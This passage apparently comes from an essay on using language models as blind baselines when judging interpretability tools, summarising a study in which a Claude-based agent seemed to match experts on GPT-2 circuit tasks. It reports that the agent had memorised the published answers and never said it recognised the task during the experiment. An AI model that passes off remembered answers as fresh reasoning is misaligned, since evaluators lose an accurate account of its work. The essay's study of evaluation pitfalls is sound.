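A language model can serve as an inexpensive blind baseline only if it hasn't seen the answer, and models are trained on most of what researchers publish. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) show in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* how hard it is to notice when a model has seen the answer. They built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 to work out what individual parts of a model do, and compared its answers with published explanations for six tasks. One task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and researchers had already published which parts of GPT-2, a small model, produce "Mary".

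The agent appeared competitive with human experts. But when Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the task, it listed the exact parts and their roles from memory. During the experiment, it had not mentioned recognising the task. Most of its explanations did not use the original paper's vocabulary, and some were wrong. So a model may have memorised the answer even when its explanations contain mistakes or use different wording. GPT-5, which graded the explanations, also showed signs of having memorised the task.

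The researchers then tested whether the agent was using its experiments at all. They mixed the experimental results with a growing share of shuffled ones. Accuracy dropped sharply only when more than 70 percent of the mixture was noise, so memory can't explain all of the agent's accuracy. Accuracy may have held steady until then because the agent was relying on memory or because it recognised the real pattern through the noise.

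A trial of a search-guiding tool underestimates how much the tool helps if the agents already remember the answers. Those agents succeed with or without the tool, so the measured uplift shrinks towards zero.

On another task, Claude seemed not to know the published result but could still guess something close to it. Haklay and colleagues count this as a pitfall because they wanted to know whether the agent reasons from evidence. But for a laboratory deciding whether to buy a tool, a good guess from general knowledge, unlike a remembered answer, is a fair baseline, because the same model could make similar guesses about the laboratory's next problem.

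To separate the two, organisers can ask the model about each case before showing it any evidence, and discard the cases it recognises. This misses anything the model learned but doesn't report. For published cases, it is safer to use a model whose training ended before publication, as Karvonen and colleagues did for the Russian replies. But older models are usually weaker, so the test may underestimate what a current one could guess.

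For decisions about investment, unpublished faults are better to use. A laboratory has a supply of these, because each new model behaves in ways its developers don't yet understand. On the day somebody first reports a fault, the laboratory can give the description to a current model and to an engineer without the tool.
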